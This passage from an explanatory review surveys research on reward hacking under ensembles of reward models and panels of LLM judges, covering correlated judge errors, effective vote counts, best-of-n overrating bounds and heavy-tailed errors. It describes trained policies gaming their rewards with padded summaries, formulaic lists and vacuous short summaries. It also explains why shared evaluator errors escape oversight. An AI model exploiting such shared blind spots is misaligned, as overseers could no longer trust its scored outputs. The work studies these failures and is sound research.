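On summaries, separate pretraining more than doubled the benefit of an ensemble, but it added less on dialogue. Five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models did about as well as one 3-billion-parameter model on summaries and slightly better on dialogue.

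PaLM 2 judged only the runs with 3-billion-parameter reward models. It also rated both kinds of ensemble clearly better than single models. Separate pretraining was significantly better than shared pretraining on summaries, but the difference on dialogue was not significant.

Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point and produced open reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a new policy for each of several KL penalty weights. The table shows the larger T5 model's average score as they weakened the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 for summaries and from 0.05 to 0.025 for dialogue, again with the mean as the aggregation rule. A weaker penalty lets the policy reach a higher proxy reward, so where the score falls, the policy has over-optimised.

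| Task and reward model size | Single model | Ensemble, same pretraining | Ensemble, separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 1.03 → −0.35 | 1.50 → 0.04 | 1.75 → 1.22 |
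| Dialogue, 770 million | 1.83 → 1.51 | 2.09 → 2.20 | 2.10 → 2.29 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 2.02 → 2.32 | 2.15 → 2.48 | 2.20 → 2.55 |

The score fell in four of the six rows for single models, in three for ensembles with shared pretraining, and in two for ensembles with separate pretraining. Those last two rows were both at the smallest model size. With 3-billion-parameter models on summaries, the two kinds of ensemble tied. But these rows compare results at equal penalties, which can leave policies at different distances from the starting policy. When Eisenstein and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence, using the median, ensembles with separate pretraining consistently did better.

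When PaLM 2 evaluated the same training runs, ensembles still did better, and separate pretraining still achieved equal or higher win rates at lower KL divergence. But win rates dropped in more cases as KL divergence increased. The T5 evaluator was trained on the same preferences as the reward models, so it probably overrated some of the same answers, and the scores in the table are likely to be too high for all three methods.

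For factual consistency, ensembles of either kind improved little on a single model.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. The mean usually gave the best or nearly the best results, with the median and the mean minus one standard deviation close behind. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse overall. On dialogue it had the lowest average reward of the four rules at every size, and with the 3-billion-parameter, separately pretrained ensemble, its improvement over a single model was only about a third of the mean's. But on summaries at the smallest size, the minimum tied for the best reward. They don't report results for the minimum in reinforcement learning, where Coste and colleagues had found that cautious aggregation helped most.

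### Answers that every member overrates

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined what the policies had learned to write. They compared policies trained on the mean score of an ensemble of separately pretrained 770-million-parameter reward models with policies trained on each member alone.

When the reward was for summary quality, the ensemble's policy wrote summaries that were too long. Their length doubled, as did the longest stretch of text they shared with the original post. When the reward was for factual consistency, the summaries became too short, and fewer of them contained numbers. When the reward was for helpfulness, the replies became formulaic, and about half of them were lists. In each case, policies trained on single members drifted in the same direction, so averaging the members' rewards cancelled little of the error.

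The members agreed less on lists. Only three of the five led to a share of about 50 per cent, but that was enough to affect the ensemble's result when it used the mean. A rule that penalises disagreement might have done better, but the researchers ran this analysis only with the mean.

Disagreement did not reveal these answers because the members of an ensemble can all extrapolate the same way far from the training data. They tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences between members change the rating. For example, five reward models might learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence. They disagree about the exact value of a sentence, but each one still raises the mean by 1 point, the minimum by 0.8 and the mean minus one standard deviation by about 0.86, so a policy can keep increasing its reward by writing more.

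The preference data explain part of this. In the Reddit data, people preferred summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Every ensemble member learned from those same labels, and reinforcement learning amplified the slight preference for length until the summaries were far longer than any that people had preferred. The data showed no similar preference for lists, which made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected replies. Something else must have led the models to reward lists, and Eisenstein and colleagues do not identify it.

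The short news summaries have a different cause. "A man appeared in court" contradicts nothing in a long report of a trial, so a reward model for factual consistency is right to score it highly, even though it is a poor summary. The members all measured only factual consistency, so more diverse pretraining could not have helped. The reward also needed to measure how much of the article a summary conveys.

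### Same labels, same leanings

Later work gives stronger evidence that reward models trained on the same preference data can share biases. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built on different Gemma and Llama models but trained on the same preference data. They rewrote answers to add a single feature, such as jargon, and compared the models' choices with those of three human raters per pair. The models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness.

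In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, labellers had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5 per cent. To test whether the training data explained the models' bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the rejected answer was full of jargon and fine-tuned the models again. The models' disagreement with people about jargon fell by 17.1 percentage points. Lists were a milder problem, because people liked the list versions about as often as the models did. A list is therefore not always an exploit, though a policy that answers half of all prompts with lists probably uses them too often.

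Five more recent reward models share some errors but not others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, padded correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest model favoured the padded versions, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that bias, penalised them and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer. Averaging the five models' scores would cancel some of these length biases, but it would not remove the bias towards confidence, because all five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure".

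Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on a Llama and a Gemma base with identical data and settings. The Llama version gave higher rankings to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. This gap narrowed but remained after training on 77,000 preferences, and mostly disappeared after roughly 100,000. At that point, reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two.

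Base models from different developers probably offer more variety than five T5 models that differ only in seed, and using them means a developer doesn't have to pretrain five models. But the more preference data the reward models share, the more alike they become, including in the mistakes they learn from labellers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also warns that different seeds or models do not guarantee different errors once optimisation begins.

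### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, even when their members are more diverse. Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about conservative rules. The findings are compatible because the experiments could detect different things.

Because the first study used gold-model labels and random noise, most of its errors were of a kind that differs between ensemble members. The researchers could also use the gold score to see exactly when over-optimisation began, though only by the gold model's standards.

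Human labels contain consistent biases, and the second study's reward models all learned them. Because the study used human labels, nobody knew the true score. Both evaluators were fallible models, and although anyone can count lists or characters, deciding that there are too many takes judgement. The study can show that ensembles miss real exploits, but not how much those exploits reduced true quality.

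The amount of optimisation also differed. Best-of-64 corresponds to at most 3.2 nats, against 8.4 for the first study's best-of-12,500, so the good best-of-n results at Google come from mild selection. Google's reinforcement learning runs were longer, at 20,000 steps against 3,000 in most of the earlier runs. At that length, subtracting the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores from their mean was not enough, at least for small reward models. On Reddit summaries, with five separately pretrained 220-million-parameter models combined this way, the evaluator's score still fell from −0.25 to −0.96 as the KL penalty weakened.

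Neither study trained the members of an ensemble on preferences from different groups of labellers, which would have directly tested whether the shared biases came from the labels.

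## Nine language-model judges that carried about two independent votes

Separate pretraining made the reward models in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles more varied, but the members of each ensemble still shared one design and one set of training labels. A panel of judges can be more varied because a language model needs only a prompt to act as a judge. A developer can therefore put the same question to models from several companies, which differ in architecture, pretraining data and human labellers. If their mistakes also differ, a majority vote should correct most of them.

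### Condorcet's theorem and a panel of three

The mathematical argument for voting comes from the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If all voters are equally accurate, are right more than half the time and err independently, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100 per cent as the jury grows.

If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. A majority of nine such judges is right 90.1 per cent of the time, but only 70 per cent if all nine always make the same mistakes. Voting can also lower accuracy. When each independent judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is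 right 35.2 per cent of the time.

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, compared a panel of three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. On three sets of factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and decided whether a model's answer contained it, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers compared the verdicts with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa,

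κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ the rate expected by chance. They also had the judges score answers to difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, and checked how closely the resulting ranking of models matched the public's.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Best member of the panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, κ | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
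| TriviaQA, κ | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, κ | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Chatbot Arena ranking, Pearson correlation | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |
| Chatbot Arena ranking, Kendall's tau | 0.667 | 0.730 | 0.778 |

The panel did better than GPT-4 on every measure and cost seven to eight times less. It also reduced the effect of each judge's bias toward its own answers. But GPT-4 did badly partly because of its prompt. When Verga and colleagues added an instruction not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725.

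### Counting the independent votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far a larger panel falls short of Condorcet's ideal. The nine judges came from seven model families, with two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek.

The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if the first is "A man is playing a guitar on stage" and the second is "The man is a professional musician", the right label is "neutral", because the second may or may not be true. In AlphaNLI, a judge reads two observations and picks the more likely of two explanations of what happened in between. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common answer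 as correct.

Write 1 when a judge gets an item wrong and 0 when it gets it right. Let σ² be the variance of these errors, assumed equal for all k judges, and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The sum of the k errors then has variance kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ², because each judge contributes σ² and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs contributes φσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

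σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k.

For n independent judges, φ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

n_eff = k/[1 + (k − 1)φ].

Survey statisticians use this formula to work out, for example, how much less they learn from interviewing five members of one household than from interviewing five strangers.

On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Halving the correlation would help more than adding any number of judges, since nine judges with φ = 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

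If two judges each get 32 per cent of items wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.391, they are both wrong on about 19 per cent of items, compared with about 10 per cent if their errors were independent.

The effective number describes the variance of an average, which doesn't translate directly into accuracy. Kohli therefore estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. Kohli first tallied how often each judge gave each label when a given label was correct, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. A simulation then drew each judge's votes independently from those frequencies and took the majority.

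| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation of errors, φ | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Shortfall of the panel (points) | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

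The panel matched its best member on MNLI and did worse than it on the other two. Adding a judge could lower accuracy. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the majority vote more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised its accuracy by 1.3 points.

The correlation between the judges is clearest on the items where all nine were right or all nine were wrong. If they had erred independently at the average rate of 32 per cent, all nine would have been right on about 29 of 1,000 MNLI items, and there would have been about a 4 per cent chance that all nine were wrong on even one item. In fact, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, including 29 where they chose the same wrong label. A unanimous verdict was therefore wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. On 26 of the 51 items, the judges' main error was to see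 a contradiction where people saw none.

Hard items produce some correlation because all judges get them wrong more often. The simulation accounted for difficulty using the three levels of human disagreement, but this explained only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall on MNLI, rising to 13.5 per cent with ten levels. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because an item can be easy for people and hard for every model. A developer who relies on a panel would still want to know about such items.

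Kohli also estimated how many independent votes people were worth, by drawing ten of the hundred labels for each item at random. Ten people were worth 5.8 independent votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, which corresponds to error correlations between about 0.08 and 0.16. The comparison favours people, because their own majority defines the correct answer. If most of the hundred annotators misread a sentence, the misreading counts as correct, and the models that read it properly are recorded as sharing an error.

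### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using judges from different companies made their errors only slightly less correlated. In Kohli's panel, two judges from the same company had an average error correlation of about 0.44 on MNLI, compared with 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all of judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

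In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. They used multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, looked at the questions both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

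Some of this must come from the questions, because a good multiple-choice question usually has one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest. But the rate also depended on which models Kim and colleagues paired. On the smaller leaderboard, it was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. Part of that may be because accurate models fail mainly on the hardest questions and on those with a wrong answer key. The result is still awkward for panels, since developers tend to pick the most accurate judges they can afford.

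Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Their measure of similarity has the same form as Cohen's kappa. Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, whether right or wrong. Chance agreement is the same probability for two independent models with the same accuracies. If two models are each 70 per cent accurate on questions with four options, their chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52. If they agree 76 per cent of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

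Similarity also affects the marks that judges give. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after controlling for the models' accuracy. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent against 41. Leaving a model off the panel that grades it therefore doesn't guarantee neutral grading, because the remaining judges may resemble it.

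A much larger panel of newer models did not raise the count. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same three tasks. The effective number of votes was 1.97 on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on AlphaNLI, all lower than for Kohli's nine judges. By the formula, these numbers imply average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the smaller panel. The increase is consistent with the finding that more capable models make more similar errors, but the two panels differ in too many ways to prove it. A different panel of 32 had an effective number of 1.68 on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

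How many votes a panel is worth also depends on what it is used for. Kohli's formula treats each vote as right or wrong, but people themselves disagree on many items. Li and colleagues therefore also compared the share of judges choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. The panel estimated the human split as well as 2.3 randomly chosen people would for MNLI, 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. Li and colleagues calculated that adding more judges of the same kind would never raise these numbers above about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A third measure, of how varied the judges' departures from the human split are, gave 4.2 to 6.5. But variety does not guarantee accuracy, and they constructed a small example in which a more varied panel matches the human split less well.

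### Weighting and choosing the judges

If some judges are better than others or repeat one another, counting every vote equally wastes information. Kohli tried three alternatives to a simple majority:

- Weighting each judge by its accuracy gave 72.2 per cent on MNLI and left the accuracy on SNLI and AlphaNLI unchanged.
- The Dawid–Skene method, which infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes without using correct answers, did worse than the majority on MNLI (70.7 per cent) and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5).
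- Weights calculated from the correlations between judges helped on MNLI and SNLI but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2 per cent.

No method closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the actual panel and the independent one, except the correlation-based weights, which Kohli considers unstable.

The test of accuracy weights was less demanding than it looks, because the nine judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64 to 72 per cent. The four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five worst 3.30, so any five judges still outvote any four, and the weights matter only when no label has five votes. Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get around the correlation goes too far. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it closes 46 per cent of the gap, although it is difficult to know which judge is best.

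Some evidence suggests that developers can do better by choosing judges that differ from one another. Li and colleagues started from panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In every case, they found a panel that was more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements ranked between fifteenth and thirty-second. The lower-ranked judges helped because the top judges had been repeating one another. But the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so gains this small might not hold on new ones.

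Disagreement among judges can also help decide which scores to discard. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that a plain average of judges was no better as a training reward than the best single judge, but that an average did beat the best single judge when it gave confident judges more weight and dropped answers on which the judges disagreed.

### Objections on behalf of panels

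The earlier success of Verga and colleagues probably had more to do with their tasks than with the explanation Kohli gives. Judges who have a reference answer rely less on their own knowledge, so gaps in that knowledge matter less. In the Chatbot Arena test, the panel only had to rank whole models, and a mistake that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. Kohli reconciles the two sets of results by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. But they report figures for every judge, and the panel beat the best one on four of five measures, though by tiny margins on the factual questions.

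Comparing a panel with its best member is also somewhat unfair, because a developer has to pick a judge before knowing which one is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it scored 68.3 per cent, nearly 4 points below the panel. A panel protects against such a bad choice. To replace it with a single judge, a developer needs enough correct labels from the task to compare the candidates.

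The choice of items is another weak point. Only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items had a label that at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed on, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from the third on which annotators disagreed most. It is questionable to count every answer other than the majority label as an error on such items, since an average of 35 per cent of annotators had chosen the panel's answer across the 51. Contested items therefore make the judges look less accurate than they are, but they don't account for the correlation between judges, because the effective number of independent votes was still only 2.67 on the 179 clearer items. Kohli also tested the nine judges on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed. The panel got 92.7 per cent right, its best member got 95.5 per cent, and the effective number was 1.99.

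Averaging can still help when the effective number of votes is low. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 score four answers to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and counted a success only when the best answer scored higher than the other three. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent with one score per answer and 81.5 per cent with the average of eight scores. Adding a sentence on what to look for in each type of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised it to 83.6 per cent.

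Much of that gain came from breaking ties. With one whole-number score from 1 to 10 per answer, 20.4 per cent of the prompts ended in a tie, which counted as a failure. Averaging eight scores reduced this to 4.5 per cent, but the share of prompts on which the judge clearly preferred a wrong answer rose from 7.9 to 14.0 per cent. If every tie in the single-score runs had been between the best answer and one other, tossing a coin to break ties would have selected the best answer on about 82 per cent of prompts, as good as eight scores without the added sentence. Averaging repeated scores from the same judge reduces random variation between calls but doesn't remove the judge's consistent errors.

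An average of several judges can clearly beat the best single judge when the judges assess different qualities. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges, each with its own rubric for a quality such as truthfulness, clarity or conciseness, to predict an overall score. The average of the ten explained 50 per cent of the variation in that score, compared with 35 per cent for the best single judge and 58 per cent for a small neural network that learned how to combine the judges. The average beat the best single judge mainly because it covered more qualities, and no single quality determines how good an answer is overall. The overall scores came from a language model playing fourteen characters, including a child and a professor, so any bias it shared with the judges would have inflated these percentages.

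### Fixed answers only

All the accuracy tests above used fixed sentence pairs, exam questions and sample answers that nobody had written or selected to win the judges' votes. The effective number is an average over such items, whereas best-of-n favours whatever the judges jointly overrate. On MNLI, nine judges from seven families agreed on a wrong label for about 3 per cent of the items, even though nobody was looking for such cases.

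## How search exploits the errors that an averaged panel shares

A mistake that all the judges make on 3 per cent of items lowers a panel's accuracy only slightly, but a search is likely to run into it. If every judge overrated the same 3 per cent of a policy's answers, a batch of 32 answers would contain at least one of them about 62 per cent of the time.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, an August 2026 preprint by Fariya Afrin and Ibne Farabi Shihab, works out how far the errors shared by an averaged panel can mislead a search. The analysis covers both reward models and prompted judges, provided their scores are on a common scale.

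### Shared and private errors

In the simplest version, judge j gives an answer the score

rⱼ = q + c + uⱼ,

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all the judges share, and uⱼ is judge j's private error. Both errors vary from answer to answer. If all the judges like long answers, the points they add for length belong to c, and if one judge misreads a sentence, that mistake belongs to its uⱼ. The formula leaves out any offset that a judge applies to a whole prompt, since it cannot change which answer has the highest mean.

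When J judges' scores are averaged, c stays as it is, because every score contains it. The private errors partly cancel. If they are independent of one another and of c, the variance of the averaged error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Let σ² be the error variance of one judge, Var(c) + Var(u), and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which here equals Var(c)/σ². The same variance is then

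σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The variance of the panel's average error is σ² divided by the effective number of judges. If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, going from one judge to four reduces the variance from σ² to 0.625σ², but adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ².

### What disagreement leaves out

Disagreement among the judges depends only on their private errors. Afrin and Shihab measure it as the average squared distance between the judges' scores and their mean. The mean contains c and so does every score, so c drops out when one is subtracted from the other. The expected disagreement is

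Var(u)(J − 1)/J.

The table compares two imaginary panels of five.

| Panel | Shared variance, Var(c) | Private variance, Var(u) | Variance of the averaged error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar judges | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| Varied judges | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The varied judges disagree ten times as much, yet their average has about half the error variance. A developer who took agreement as a sign of reliability would choose the wrong panel. Discarding every answer on which the judges disagree has a similar problem, because the remaining answers include those that all the judges overrate.

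Disagreement can still help find errors that judges don't share. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how unlikely one model's answer was according to a second model. An unlikely answer was reliably a sign of a wrong one in most of the settings tested, but the measure did worse than chance for one pair of models whose accuracies were only a point apart. The tests used fixed benchmarks, where nobody had searched for answers that would satisfy both models.

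Using disagreement to choose training data has not clearly helped either. In a small trial using three random seeds, Afrin and Shihab trained one policy on prompts on which the judges disagreed and another on random prompts. A separate judge scored the first policy higher each time, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 points. The 95 per cent interval for the average difference ran from −0.023 to 0.069, so the trial was too small to show a benefit or rule one out.

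Even a calculation more sophisticated than averaging could not reveal the shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose that all five judges give a padded answer 7 and a plain answer 6. They would give these scores if the padded answer were better by 1 point, but also if it were worse by 2 points and every judge added 3 points for padding.

For the general proof, let h be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero. Adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from the shared error leaves every score unchanged, and therefore anything computed from the scores. To separate quality from shared error, a developer needs either information from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave.

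*CARE* (2026) models the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and shared influences such as length, then separates quality from those influences without using correct answers. Its guarantee holds only if the scores have the structure the model assumes, and no one can fully confirm that from the scores alone.

### How far the chosen answer is overrated

Suppose that a developer draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Let ē be the averaged error and v its variance. Afrin and Shihab assume that the errors have thin tails, so that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution. More exactly, they assume that the average of exp(λē) is at most exp(λ²v/2) for every number λ.

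The chosen answer cannot be overrated by more than the largest error among the K candidates. For any positive λ, exp(λ × the largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λē) over all K candidates, and the average of that sum is at most K exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ shows that the expected largest error is at most

(log K)/λ + λv/2.

This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), which gives the bound

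√(2v log K).

The next table shows this calculation for K = 32 and σ = 1. The last two columns give the expected results when true quality is also normal with variance 1, as in Afrin and Shihab's simulation. The best of 32 such candidates has an expected quality of 2.07.

| Panel | v | Bound on overrating | Expected overrating | Expected quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
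| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Endlessly many judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 1.69 |
| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |

Four independent judges do better than any number of judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. Searching over more answers also cancels the benefit of averaging. An infinitely large panel with that correlation, choosing among 1,024 answers, has the same bound, 2.63, as one judge choosing among 32.

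The bound is loose. In the simulations, the average overrating never exceeded 56 per cent of it. A second bound, on how much worse the chosen answer is than the best candidate, is twice as large and even looser. The actual loss never exceeded 12 per cent of that bound.

The thin-tailed model also leaves out the worst outcome, in which further search lowers true quality. Its errors are normal and do not depend on quality, so they can slow the rise in true quality but cannot reverse it.

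The bounds still hold when a search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, as long as the errors stay centred on zero and thin-tailed at every step. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards answers that the judges systematically overrate.

### Five reward models on school mathematics

Afrin and Shihab's test on real judges used five small reward models. Three were versions of DeBERTa, an older Microsoft language model, and the other two were built on Gemma and Mistral models. SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model, wrote 32 answers to each of 320 school mathematics problems. An answer counted as good if its final result was correct.

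Five judges can form 31 panels, counting single judges, and the researchers tested them all on the same answers. To compare panel sizes, they averaged the results of all panels of each size, so that one unusually good or bad judge would not skew the comparison. They fitted the aggregation rules on 120 problems, used 80 to estimate error variances, and kept the last 120 for the final comparison.

Using five judges instead of one cut the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.080 to 0.139. It also raised the share of problems with a correct chosen answer by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging can reduce overrating without improving the choice of answers, because an average of five scores is usually less extreme than a single judge's score. The gain in correct answers is therefore the more important result, though it is small.

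No aggregation rule reliably beat the plain mean on quality. Out of the 120 test problems, the rules chose a correct answer this often:

- Best single judge, picked on other problems: 9
- CARE: 11
- Plain mean: 12
- Lowest score: 13
- Mean minus a penalty for disagreement: 13
- Weights based on the judges' error variances and correlations: 13

A perfect selector would have scored 44, and picking at random would have scored about 4. The rules differed more in how much they overrated their choices. The best single judge overrated its choices by 0.104 more than the mean did, and every other rule except the weighted average also overrated its choices more than the mean did.

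The test could not have detected a modest difference between rules. SmolLM2 solved only 3 per cent of the items, and for most problems none of the 32 answers was correct. The best rules beat the mean by one problem. Best-of-32 is also mild optimisation, at most 2.5 nats, whereas Coste and colleagues found that conservative rules helped most in long reinforcement learning runs.

In an earlier experiment, the researchers measured errors against a separate reward model instead of an answer key. A panel of four judges had an effective number of about 1.5. Compared with one judge, it reduced the overrating of the answer chosen from 32 candidates by 33 per cent for one generator and 46 per cent for another, but it narrowed the quality gap between that answer and the best candidate by only 10 and 16 per cent. They tested just one panel of four, so its particular judges may explain part of the difference.

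Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the theory into a guarantee, or certificate, that applies to scores with a known range and doesn't assume thin tails. Their method estimates the error variance from pairs of answers to the same problem and adds an allowance for sampling error. With 80 pairs, the median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance was about 0.61. In all 855 cases, the guarantee was no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale, so it ruled nothing out. A useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

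### If large errors are less rare

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, for which the chance of an error above t eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, and a developer keeps only answers that score above some threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, raising the threshold eventually brings expected quality back to that of an unselected answer, because nearly all extreme scores then come from ordinary answers with huge errors. If the error's tail is sufficiently thin and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

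A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A policy could give answers with errors above 1,000 a total probability of 1 in 1,000. This would raise its average reward by at least 1 point, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Giving answers with errors above a million a total probability of 1 in a million would also raise the average by at least 1 point, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the errors were normal with variance 1, the first policy would have a divergence of about 500 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, policies with arbitrarily high reward and almost no KL divergence always exist, though training may not find them.

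An average of heavy-tailed errors still has a heavy tail. If five judges had independent private errors with the 1/t³ tail, their average error would exceed a large value t about one twenty-fifth as often as one judge's error, but that probability would fall no faster as t grew. The lowest of the five errors would exceed t with probability 1/t¹⁵, because all five judges would have to make a huge mistake on the same answer. The worst-case rule would therefore protect much better against rare private errors, but neither rule would reduce a heavy-tailed shared error.

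The scores from the two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly thin-tailed. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, gave approximately normal scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens that would earn extreme scores. Producing the best string 1 per cent of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model and gained less than 0.03 points. They could not search every possible string, and thin-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are thin-tailed.

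Kwa and colleagues think that over-optimisation happens anyway because errors depend on quality. This can be enough even when all the scores are normal. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, considered correct answers that score higher on average and wrong answers whose scores are more spread out. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

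n = exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)²/(2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)],

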